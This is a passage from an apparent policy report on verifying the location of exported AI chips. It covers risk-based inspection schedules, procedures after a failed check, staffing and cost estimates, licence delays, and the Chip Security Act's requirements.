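BIS could apply the cheaper checks everywhere and reserve frequent visits for sites where diversion is more likely. A site might count as high-risk if its owner is new or has recently changed, if it bought its chips through resellers, or if it keeps them off the internet. Officials should also consider location, looking beyond the five countries that came under licensing in November, since the traders Kondi followed also used Vietnam and India.

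One possible schedule would be:

| Check | Low-risk site | High-risk site |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Trace 59 sampled chips a year | Trace a sample from every shipment |
| Chips in storage | Shipment records and a deadline for the first start | The same, with cameras or an inspector opening sampled crates |
| Timed replies | Weekly, at unpredictable times | Daily, at unpredictable times |
| Video walkthrough | Once a year, at an hour's notice | Every three months, at an hour's notice |
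| Site visit | A 1-in-36 chance each month; 59 chips | A 1-in-4 chance each month; 299 chips |
| Return request | Only if other checks disagree | Five chips every three months |
| Cloud customers | Report twice a year | Report every three months, with ownership checks on the largest customers |

Offline sites would have a sealed landmark inside the building and more frequent visits instead of the timed replies. At other sites, the software would provide most of the routine evidence, and officials could visit earlier than planned if its results looked odd.

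A high-risk site would have an 82 percent chance of at least one visit in any six months, and a low-risk site about 16 percent. Every low-risk site should face some chance of a visit from BIS, because smugglers would otherwise try to get their sites classified as low-risk.

With 200 low-risk and 40 high-risk sites, inspectors would make about 187 routine visits a year, compared with 720 if all 240 sites were treated as high-risk. The saving depends on classifying sites correctly, so officials should review the classification whenever a site changes owners or its orders suddenly grow. Under this schedule, Megaspeed would have been a high-risk buyer from its first order.

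## Responding when a check fails

Most failed checks will have innocent causes. The largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and many data centres sit behind firewalls, so CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns against treating a missing signal as reliable evidence of diversion. Exporters need a fixed procedure for finding out what happened, with deadlines short enough that a smuggler can't use the delay to move more chips.

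### Sorting the causes

The pattern of a failure often suggests its cause.

| Cause | What the registry is likely to show | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or idle chips | A whole rack or hall stops at the same moment | Power or network logs; the chips answer when staff restart them |
| Repair | One chip or board stops | The depot's receipt; a new chip appears in the same server |
| Relocation | Whole servers stop, then answer from another place | Notice of the move and authorisation for the new site |
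| Record error | The chip answers, but its server, owner or site doesn't match | The original invoice or delivery record |
| Tampering | An invalid signature, altered software or a sudden change in reply time | An engineer's examination of the server |
| Diversion | Whole servers stop for good, or never start | Nobody can produce the chips |

A smuggler will try to pass off a diversion as an outage or a repair, because either would explain why a chip has stopped responding. The owner should therefore support any such explanation with evidence from someone else, such as the power company or the repair depot.

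Undeclared moves can also make a failed check hard to interpret. CNAS (2025) proposes that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. A trusted-trade regime could also require notice of moves between an owner's own sites. If servers then went missing without notice, officials would have one less innocent explanation to consider.

### From a missed reply to a decision

Avellar and Grunewald would use timed checks first, follow up odd results by video, and keep visits for risky exports and unexplained cases. A timetable based on that order could look like this, with days counted from the first failed check:

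| Step | Deadline | Who acts | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | Day 1 | Operator of the landmark servers | Software, by a fixed rule |
| Question the owner | Day 4 | Exporter | Exporter's compliance officer |
| Look by video | Day 7 | Auditor | Auditor |
| Report an unexplained failure | Day 7 | Exporter | Nobody: the report is compulsory |
| Visit the site | Day 14 | Auditor or BIS | BIS |
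| Restore or suspend status | Day 21 | BIS | A named BIS official |

Reporting should be mandatory because the exporter will be tempted to accept a weak excuse from a good customer. The Chip Security Act would make reporting a legal duty. If the exporter finds direct evidence of diversion, such as a replica server, it should tell BIS within a day.

Suppose 128 of the 1,024 chips in Johor miss their check on Monday 7 June 2027. The other 896 answer, so the building's internet connection is working. Repeat checks also fail, so the exporter questions the data centre. On Thursday the manager replies that a coolant leak damaged 16 servers, which are now at a repair depot in Singapore. On Friday an auditor calls the depot by video. If staff there can show the servers and get signed replies from those that still work, the exporter records the repair and sets a date for the servers' return. If the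 depot has no record of the servers, the exporter reports to BIS by 14 June, an auditor visits by 21 June and BIS decides by 28 June.

From day 4, the exporter would also hold new deliveries to any site that had not explained the failure. An honest but disorganised owner could lose up to 17 days this way, so owners would have a strong reason to keep good repair records.

### Suspending and restoring status

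A suspension should cover only the sites or companies that the evidence implicates. If chips are missing from one site, that site should lose its licence-free deliveries. If the owner lied or refused a visit, all of its sites should lose them. The exporter should lose its own status only if it missed a deadline, hid evidence or ignored clear warnings. A designer that exports 400,000 chips a year will have some dishonest customers, and it would soon stop looking for them if BIS suspended it each time it found one.

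BIS should give written reasons for suspending an exporter, and the suspension should lapse after 30 days unless BIS renews it. The hold on the suspect site should not lapse, or smugglers would benefit whenever BIS fell behind. An official outside the enforcement unit should hear appeals.

To regain a site's status, its owner would have to account for the missing chips. If they are gone, the owner should show how it happened and remove whoever was responsible. An auditor should then check a sample of 299 of the remaining chips, and the site should spend at least a year on the high-risk schedule. A suspended exporter could return at the entry tier, where officials still review each order.

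### How many alarms officials can handle

Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million tracked chips. Over a year, the checks flag 80 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 990,000. More than half of the alarms are then false. The table compares this case with one in which the checks wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of the undiverted chips. It assumes that an analyst needs four hours to deal with each alarm and has 1,600 hours a year for the work.

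| | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 45% | 89% |
| Diverted chips missed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Analysts needed | 45 | 22 |
| Annual cost | $22 million | $11 million |

The cost per analyst comes from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the testimony Kessler gave to Congress as head of BIS. He asked to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its budget from $122 million to $301 million, an increase of about $484,000 per new position. Desk analysts should cost less than agents who need vehicles or overseas postings, so the table probably overstates the cost.

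Grouping the alarms by server would reduce analysts' work more than lowering the error rate would. If the alarms came from full servers of eight chips each, and a server took no longer to investigate than a single chip, six analysts could handle all 17,900. Exporters would also resolve many false alarms before BIS saw them. BIS should reopen a random sample of the cases exporters close, because an exporter could close a case to hide a real diversion.

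The true alarms would take much more work. If the 8,000 chips went missing in lots of 128, there would be about 63 smuggling cases. Assigning two agents to each for a year would require 126 agents and cost about $61 million.

The share of alarms that are false will also rise if the programme reduces smuggling. If smugglers had diverted only 1,000 of the million chips, a system with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would correctly flag 800 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 others. Staff may stop taking alarms seriously when 93 percent are false, so the false-alarm rate has to fall along with smuggling.

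BIS is not ready for this work. Kessler testified in July 2026 that enforcement officials already had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October, to change that. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the money would pay for 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers. BIS would also increase the number of its enforcement officers abroad from 25 to 65. The 63 invented cases would occupy more than two-fifths of the new agents.

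Congress has not yet provided the money. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill with the full $450 million, which is $215 million more than in fiscal 2026, according to its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November. That bill would give BIS $414.2 million, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republicans. The $35.8 million difference between the two bills would pay for about 74 posts at $484,000 each.

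Neither bill has become law. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that a temporary measure funds federal agencies until 11 December, and that Congress will probably pass another at existing spending levels. The administration has suggested extending temporary funding to 31 March. If Congress did so without making an exception for BIS, half the fiscal year would pass before the bureau could start hiring on the scale it requested.

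Funding for agents would also not deliver the faster licences promised under trusted trade. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticises BIS's budget statement for not mentioning any expansion of licensing, guidance or support for exporters. The 38 engineers would do some licensing work, but Kessler said their main purpose was to support enforcement. GAO, Congress's audit office, has found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and assesses its staffing needs one year at a time.

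### Who should hold the tracking data

Conklin hopes the outside monitor he proposes would resolve conflicts and build trust between industry and government, but he doesn't specify who would hold the data or what the monitor could do with it.

Competitors and thieves would want the data, as well as spies and saboteurs. Daily replies show how many chips a company has switched on, so a competitor could use them to estimate how busy the company is. A list of sites would help thieves find servers worth $300,000 each.

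Leaving the data with exporters would limit the damage from any one data theft. A commentary in the Washington Examiner defends the Chip Security Act by arguing that companies would keep control of their data and would only have to detect and report possible diversion. But each exporter would then decide which alarms to take seriously, including some about its best customers.

BIS has less reason to ignore an alarm, but a government database covering every seller would be an obvious target for spies. In 2023, hackers that Microsoft traced to China broke into the email of Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce. Companies may also worry about what else BIS would do with the data, since the bureau runs the investigations that lead to import tariffs on semiconductors and other goods.

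An independent monitor could reduce both problems if it had a narrow job. It would run the landmark servers, as CSET recommends, and send each alarm to the exporter and BIS at the same time, so that neither could ignore it unnoticed. The monitor would need each chip's number and the landmark it should answer, but the owner's name and street address would stay in the BIS registry. A thief would then have to break into two systems to connect a chip's activity with its owner.

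The monitor could still be too lenient if exporters chose and paid it, as the Gujarat trial suggests. BIS used a better arrangement in its 2018 settlement with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. ZTE had to pay for compliance monitors for ten years, but BIS selected them and they answered to BIS. A chip monitor also should not sell other services to exporters. Conklin's employer, Exiger, would have to choose between monitoring chip companies and selling them screening software.

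The programme's rules should allow the data to be used only for enforcing export controls and measuring how well the checks work. They should expressly forbid using the data in tariff investigations, trade negotiations or anything sold to investors. The monitor could delete most records of passed checks after a year and keep one a month for five years, which is normally how long BIS has to bring a case.

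### Making it pay to report

An exporter that finds and reports diversion has to fare better than a competitor that never looked. The current policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only partly achieves this. BIS (2024) changed how it sets penalties and its rules on voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violation. Disclosure can reduce the penalty considerably. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) explains that failing to disclose a significant violation now counts against the company.

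That threat works only on a company that has found a violation, because a company that never looked has nothing to disclose. The rule against "self-blinding" is meant to deal with companies that avoid looking, but it is much harder to prove that a company chose not to know than that it hid a report.

Criminal policy has also become more lenient. Under the Justice Department's March 2026 policy, the presumption is that prosecutors will not charge a company that reports itself and meets the policy's conditions. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* calls this materially better for companies than the earlier presumption of a non-prosecution agreement.

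Some evidence suggests that leniency produces more reports. After BIS began announcing its new policies in 2022, significant disclosures rose by nearly 30 percent in a year and useful tips from industry by nearly 20 percent, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*. But the United States also imposed sweeping controls on exports to Russia in 2022, which gave companies many more rules they could violate, so the increase may owe as much to those controls as to the new policies.

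Research on American environmental law suggests that leniency works best when companies already fear being caught. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that factories were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them. An earlier study by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that companies mostly disclosed minor violations, such as paperwork failures. BIS should therefore judge its policy by whether it learns about missing servers, not by the number of disclosures.

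Penalties in individual cases seem to favour companies that disclose their own violations. *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long 2026) compares four BIS settlements. Two companies that disclosed paid $500,000 and $1 million, while two that did not paid $252.5 million and $300 million. Much of the gap reflects what the companies did. GlobalFoundries, which paid $500,000, had shipped about $17 million worth of wafers to a blacklisted company, while Seagate, which paid $300 million, had sold Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of hard drives. Seagate still paid about nine times as much as a share of the goods' value, 27 percent against 3 percent. But it had also kept selling after its competitors stopped, so disclosure explains only part of the difference.

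Companies that report their own violations to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still be fined. Exyte disclosed its violations and paid $1.5 million, against a maximum penalty of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if BIS becomes harsher towards companies that report themselves, more may deal with violations internally instead of disclosing them.

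If BIS discovers a quarter of diversions by itself, the discount for disclosure would have to exceed 75 percent before reporting cost a company less than silence. Suppose the full penalty is $10 million. A company that stays silent would pay $2.5 million on average, while one that reports and has its penalty halved would pay $5 million. The risk of prison or extra penalties for concealment would lower the discount needed.

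BIS could also increase the chance of discovering a violation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) would let the bureau spend part of its budget on rewards for informants. If tips from employees raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a company would pay the same on average whether it stayed silent or reported itself in return for half the penalty.

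Removing the penalty for verified exporters would be simpler. An exporter that had carried out its checks and reported a customer's diversion by day 7 would pay nothing and keep its status. This protection should not cover an exporter whose staff took part in the diversion, or one that kept supplying the same customer.

### Once a chip is in China

Even when a failed check does mean diversion, it rarely shows where the chip has gone, because a smuggler has no reason to let a chip in Shenzhen respond to an American server. Investigators can start from the serial numbers, the last known owner and the date each chip's identity was last verified. They can compare these with the sources BIS already uses, which Feldgoise, in his interview with Tavenner, listed as trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, self-disclosures and end-use checks.

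American agents can seize chips that are still in the United States. In a Texas case announced in December 2025, they seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Police in Malaysia or Singapore may be able to stop a shipment if they hear about it in time. American agents have no power to seize chips in China, and the Chinese government has little reason to return them.

The remaining remedies punish people or make the chips less useful. BIS can fine the companies involved, put buyers on the Entity List or ban a firm from receiving American goods, and prosecutors can seek extradition. Fines work best against established companies, because a shell company that has already closed will not pay. The three civil settlements that Kessler highlighted in July, with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, all involved large businesses with assets in the United States.

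The manufacturer can also refuse to repair missing chips or supply parts for them. But Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, so refusing would raise the smuggler's costs without putting the chips out of use.

Switching the chips off remotely would be more effective, but Nvidia says current chips have no such feature. The Chip Security Act would not require one either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

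An alarm is therefore most useful for protecting chips that have not yet shipped. If the Johor data centre ordered another 1,024 chips every month, a hold on day 4 would block its next delivery, but if BIS had to wait six months for an inventory report, the buyer could receive up to 6,144 more chips before then.

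## What tracking costs in money and time

Holding back deliveries also makes honest data centres wait, which is hard to reconcile with Conklin's promise that tracking need not reduce companies' speed, scale or profit. The published cost estimates cover only the software and servers, which are a small part of the total, so although they are very low, they give his promise little support.

### Two estimates for the software

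In 2024 IAPS estimated that checking chips' locations by software would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed that several dozen landmark servers would be enough for the whole world. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, figures it called "extremely tentative". At those prices, 36 servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years.

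Two years later, Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the firmware alone would cost under $1 million and that servers would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server range matches an estimate, which Transformer attributes to IAPS, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The newer estimate is higher than the earlier one because it assumes about 3 to 14 times as many servers, each costing 4 to 12 times as much to run.

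A few dozen servers may be enough to show that a chip is not in China, but locating it more precisely takes more. An undated IAPS design note cites studies that used 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States to locate machines to within about 100 km. The higher price per server also allows for more security. Renting servers from cloud companies could lower the price, but the newer estimate is safer for budgeting.

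Both estimates leave out most of the work. According to the design note, owners would have to change their firewalls to let the checks through. Most AI chips also can't run the exchange alone, so the server's main processor has to pass on the signed replies. Someone has to correct the registry, check customers, visit sites and investigate alarms. Avellar and Grunewald considered the burden on companies and BIS when they chose their methods, but judged it only qualitatively.

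The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add $12 million to federal spending from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. BIS's budget request implies a cost of $484,000 per post, so the money would pay for about four posts a year.

### A budget for a million chips

Suppose that a million exported AI chips are in use and that each sold for $30,000, for a total of $30 billion. That price is between Burga's $25,000 and Harithas's $40,000. A million chips is a realistic number. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China alone between December 2025 and May 2026.

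The table shows what it might cost to track the million chips for a year. The firmware and server figures and the low audit figure come from published estimates, and the other amounts are assumptions for this example. In the low case, smugglers divert 1,000 chips, the checks wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the rest, and analysts handle alarms from the same server together. In the high case, smugglers divert 10,000 chips, the checks wrongly flag 1 percent of the rest, and analysts handle each flagged chip separately. In both cases, the checks catch 80 percent of diverted chips.

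| Item | Who pays | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Chip designer | Whole cost falls in the first year | $1m | $1m |
| Landmark servers | Chip designer | 100 or 500 servers at $25,000 | $2.5m | $12.5m |
| Registry | BIS | Software, security and correcting errors | $3m | $6m |
| Customer due diligence | Exporters and resellers | Extra checks on 1,000 firms at $5,000 or $20,000 each | $5m | $20m |
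| Audits | Exporters, through a fee | 1,008 visits, including repeats, at $3,000 or $15,000 | $3m | $15m |
| Site work | Data centres | 240 sites at $10,000 or $50,000 each | $2.4m | $12m |
| Downtime | Data centres | One or four hours per chip at $3 an hour | $3m | $12m |
| Sorting alarms | BIS | 1 or 45 analysts | $0.5m | $22m |
| Investigating diversion | BIS | 14 or 126 agents | $6.8m | $61m |
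| **Total** | | | **$27.2m** | **$161.5m** |
| **Per chip** | | | **$27** | **$162** |

The server network costs $2.50 to $12.50 per chip, less than a tenth of the total in both the low and high cases. The largest item in both is investigating diversion, which is arguably a cost of smuggling rather than tracking, since officials should look for stolen chips however they learn of them. Without investigations, the total falls to between $20 million and $101 million, and the largest item is customer due diligence in the low case and sorting alarms in the high case. Either way, most of the money pays for people's time.

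Even the audits would strain the government if private firms did not carry them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and those covered every kind of controlled goods. The 1,008 visits in the budget, all for AI chips, would increase that total by more than half.

If each chip stays in use for five years and annual costs don't change, tracking it would cost $132 to $804, or 0.4 to 2.7 percent of its price. Companies would pay $81 to $359 of this and the government the rest. Avellar and Grunewald are right that the software is cheap compared with chip makers' profit margins, and even the companies' share of the full programme is modest.

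Tracking adds little to the price of an advanced chip because the chips are so expensive. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* points out that defence buyers can absorb the cost of extra security, while buyers of mass-market electronics may not pay for it. A company that spent $359 to track a $300 graphics card would more than double its cost. Smugglers also trade in the more powerful gaming chips, but if the programme covered gaming chips, the cost of tracking would no longer be small relative to the price.

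### Buyers who refuse

The budget omits any sales lost because customers don't want American officials to know where their chips are. The chip industry has long argued that requirements that apply only to American companies help their foreign rivals. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Export Control* says "excessive and unilateral" restrictions make it harder to compete with companies that don't face the same paperwork. Transformer reports that the association and other trade groups warned in their July 2025 letter about the Chip Security Act that tracking could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals".

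A buyer may object to tracking even if it costs nothing. Nvidia fears that foreign customers will treat any tracking feature as a possible backdoor. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) add that stricter customer checks raise counterintelligence concerns in the buyer's country and can encourage that country to rely on its own computing. The memo is mainly about China, but a government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could react the same way.

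A small number of refusals would be expensive. If buyers of 1 percent of the million chips went elsewhere, exporters would lose $300 million in revenue. Assuming that half the price is profit, they would lose $150 million in profit, nearly as much as the whole programme costs in the high case.

Chipmakers would lose this money only if they could not sell the chips to someone else and the buyer had an alternative. While demand exceeds supply, another customer will take the chips. A buyer also can't avoid a rule that covers all American AI chips by switching from Nvidia to AMD. The main foreign alternative is Huawei. Tang and Tran report that its chips generally trail the H200 in software, networking and energy efficiency, and that researchers expected Chinese factories to make fewer than half a million comparable processors in 2026. China needs most of those itself. The industry's warning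 is therefore weak for the best chips today, but it will become stronger as Chinese production grows.

Supporters of tracking reply that trade suffers more without it, because officials who can't tell which buyers are diverting chips restrict whole countries. IAPS argued in 2024 that tracking could reduce the need for such bans and licence requirements. Since then, BIS has required licences for five countries because of the risk of diversion there, which supports the claim that officials restrict whole countries. If a rule of this kind affected a tenth of exports and companies lost 5 percent of those sales, they would sell 5,000 fewer chips a year and lose $75 million in annual profit, slightly more than their $72.5 million share of the tracking budget in the high case.

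But tracking spares companies that loss only if the government relaxes the rule in return. It has not done so yet, so an exporter that monitors its sales to Malaysia pays for the tracking and still has to wait for a licence.

### How long a licence takes

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its annual report. By law, it has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren compared the 62 days with an average of 38 in 2023 and asked whether staff losses had caused the increase. But the annual report gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the increase happened before the current administration took office. BIS also went through a 43-day government shutdown in 2025.

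These averages cover everything from firearms to laboratory equipment. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, in Transport Topics, cites data from the Semiconductor Industry Association's members showing an average of 76 days for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain in the first half of 2025. These may have been unusually difficult cases, because a person familiar with the bureau's work told the reporters that such sales need a licence only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist.

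Two surveys found much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 technology exporters, most of them in the chip industry, in early 2026. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports on a July survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council, a trade group.

| Source | What it covers | Wait |
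|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | All goods, 2025 | Average of 62 days |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Chips for allies, first half of 2025 | Average of 76 days |
| CSIS | 20 firms with China as a main market | Median of 210 days |
| CSIS | 7 other firms | Median of 135 days |
| Zheng | Companies with pending licences | 66% had waited at least three months, 31% for one to two years |

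The official average and the surveys can both be accurate. BIS counts only applications it has finished, so one that has been waiting for a year does not affect the average until BIS decides it. Thousands of routine cases also lower the average. The surveys reached companies through trade groups that want faster licensing, and CSIS acknowledges that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. None of the figures covers AI chips separately.

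In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of respondents said they had lost business or contracts because of the delays. Those who knew about other countries' systems said most allied governments decide within 60 days. Zheng reports that 73 percent of respondents lost sales to Chinese competitors because of delays, and 55 percent to other foreign competitors. But most of the pending licences in her survey were for goods that foreign companies also sell. The Semiconductor Industry Association's claim that delays "even of a few days" send buyers elsewhere is more plausible for those goods than for a top Nvidia processor.

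Export licences for AI chips have also been delayed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* reports that officials told Reuters in August 2025 that BIS had its worst backlog in more than 30 years, and that Nvidia's H20 was among the products waiting. Months after the White House agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, the company had not sold any there. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* attributes this to delays at BIS. Those delays can't be the whole explanation, because the House records of the 879,000 approved chips mark them "Approved, not shipped". Tang and Tran describe Beijing's efforts to limit imports, which faster American licensing would not change.

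### What 80 days are worth

Suppose the Johor data centre orders 1,024 chips at $30,000 each, for a total of $30.7 million. An ordinary exporter waits 90 days for a licence, while a verified exporter ships in 10. The value of the 80 days saved depends on several assumptions:

- The chips are finished and sit in a warehouse until the licence arrives.
- The buyer pays on delivery, and it costs the seller 10 percent a year to finance its stock.
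- Half the price is profit, and the longer wait adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the buyer cancels.
- Once installed, each chip is busy 60 percent of the time and earns the data centre $2 per busy hour after power and staff.

The seller's financing cost per chip is:

price × annual rate × days ÷ 365 = $30,000 × 0.10 × 80 ÷ 365 = $658

| Cost of the extra 80 days | Per chip | Whole order |
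|---|---|---|
| Seller's financing | $658 | $0.67m |
| Seller's expected loss from cancellations | $750 | $0.77m |
| Buyer's lost earnings | $2,304 | $2.36m |

The rows should not simply be added together. The buyer keeps its money 80 days longer, which offsets the seller's financing cost if both pay the same interest rate. The buyer's loss is also an upper limit, because the data centre could run the chips 80 days longer at the end of their lives, although the chips would earn less by then.

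Each day of waiting costs the seller about $8.22 per chip in financing. To cover the companies' five-year share of the tracking budget, the seller would have to save 10 days of waiting in the low case and 44 in the high case. If the government also charged companies for its own costs, that would rise to 16 and 98 days. Saving 80 days would then not cover the high case through lower financing costs alone, but fewer cancellations could make up the difference.

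The exporter would pay to track every enrolled chip but would save time only on those that need a licence. If three in ten chips needed a licence, the average financing saving would fall from $658 to $197 per chip. That would cover the cost of tracking in the low case but not in the high case.

The saving would also shrink if the exporter applied for its licence while the factory was still making the chips. In the CSIS survey, 85 percent of companies said they already allow for licensing delays in their sales planning, although 42 percent still reported the cost of holding stock.

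### Whether pre-approval would save the time

A verified exporter could not ship in 10 days if its application went through the normal process. BIS has nine days for its first review, and other agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation. Shipping that quickly would require officials to approve the exporter and buyer before the order arrived, then check only that the shipment matched what they had approved.

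Replacing many individual licences with fewer, broader ones would help with delays caused by staff shortages. Transport Topics reports that the unit that handles licences has lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees, including at least 15 licensing officers. Suppose verified exporters now submit 1,000 applications a year, each taking 20 staff hours, and BIS replaces them with 100 broader licences that take 60 hours each. The work falls from 20,000 hours to 6,000, which frees almost nine full-time officers, minus the time officers spend admitting exporters to the programme. If BIS moved verified exporters' applications to the front of the queue without reducing the work, other companies would wait longer.

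Pre-approval would do less to reduce delays among BIS's leaders, whose decisions can depend on more than proof of where last year's chips are. According to Transport Topics, Kessler, the head of BIS, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the bureau denied that closer control had caused a backlog. Several companies in the CSIS survey said their China applications seemed to be waiting at the final stage for guidance from BIS's leaders. Approvals for Nvidia and Cerebras to ship chips to the Gulf also required the buyers' countries to invest in the United States.

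Officials can also move quickly when their leaders want them to. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff in recent months to speed up approvals of H200 sales, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. An exporter that can get a fast decision through good relations with him has less reason to pay for tracking. The 10-day route would therefore have to bind political appointees as well as licensing officers.

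### Which costs depend on design

How much time tracking takes depends mostly on its design. An exporter can lose little or no time if BIS approves its buyers in advance and puts holds only on sites with unexplained alarms. Data centres can avoid most of the downtime by installing the firmware during routine maintenance. Tang and Tran warn that location checks accurate only to a few hundred miles will produce more false alarms near borders. More landmark servers there could reduce these alarms, and 19 servers cost $25,000 a year in total, less than one BIS post.

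Tracking gets harder as the chip trade grows. Expanding the software costs little, but twice as many new buyers need twice as many ownership checks, and smugglers are harder to spot in a larger trade. If Congress funds the software but not the investigators, nobody will follow up the programme's alerts, and honest exporters will still pay for the checks.

How tracking affects an exporter's profit depends on the customer. For most buyers of $30,000 chips, the cost of tracking is too small to decide a sale. However tracking is designed, exporters will lose customers who refuse to let the US government know where their chips are. Some exporters will also lose buyers who were profitable because nobody asked where the chips went next. Conklin's promise does not hold for those sales, and stopping them is one purpose of the controls.

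## Writing the duties into law and winning acceptance abroad

Nvidia can make its own customers run tracking software, but it could drop that policy next year, and AMD and the server builders don't have to copy it. The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal duty for all these companies. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in the Senate.

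The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a rewritten version of the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga revised it again in June, when he offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the duties in detail, though negotiators may have changed some of them before December.

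### What the Act would require

The Act would cover the advanced chips that BIS already controls, and servers containing them, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It would exclude gaming cards, ordinary central processors and network switches. A manufacturer such as TSMC would have no duties for chips that another company designed, and no duties would apply to chips inside the United States.

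Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country that Commerce names. The June version lists four kinds:

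- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic written statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

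The bill requires only one mechanism, and Commerce may choose different ones for different regions and companies. The text is less strict than what one supporter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, called for when she said that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). An American cloud company that controls, repairs and disposes of its own chips could comply with a signed statement, without timing any replies from the chips.

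The written statement is the part of the Act most like trusted trade, because it gives some firms an easier way to comply. As in the November 2026 licensing rule, American ownership is the surest way to qualify. A foreign company could also qualify if Commerce found it reliable, but the conditions on control, repair and disposal mention only American companies and their subsidiaries. Commerce would have to decide what a company from Singapore, for example, must show to be considered reliable.

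The invented Johor data centre shows which chips the duty would cover. Suppose the Act became law on 31 December 2026 and the duty began a year later. The 1,024 chips arrived in Malaysia in February 2027, too early to need a mechanism. When the data centre sells 16 servers to the Penang company in March 2028, the duty applies to the 128 chips inside them because they have changed hands within a foreign country. It does not apply to the 896 that stay in Johor, although Commerce could still check where they are and who owns them.

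The duty also concerns only forbidden destinations. If the owner moved a server from Johor to Bangkok without permission, a timed check could correctly show that it was not in China. A trusted-trade regime would need a stricter test of whether the chip is at its approved site.

### What changed after May 2025

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was shorter and stricter. The table compares it with the passages Rehman quotes from the committee version.

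| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| What each chip needs | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably detects illegal diversion to a country of concern |
| Deadline for Commerce to require it | 180 days | One year |
| What a company must report | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has been tampered with | A mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or evidence of tampering |
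| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Power to require them | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may |

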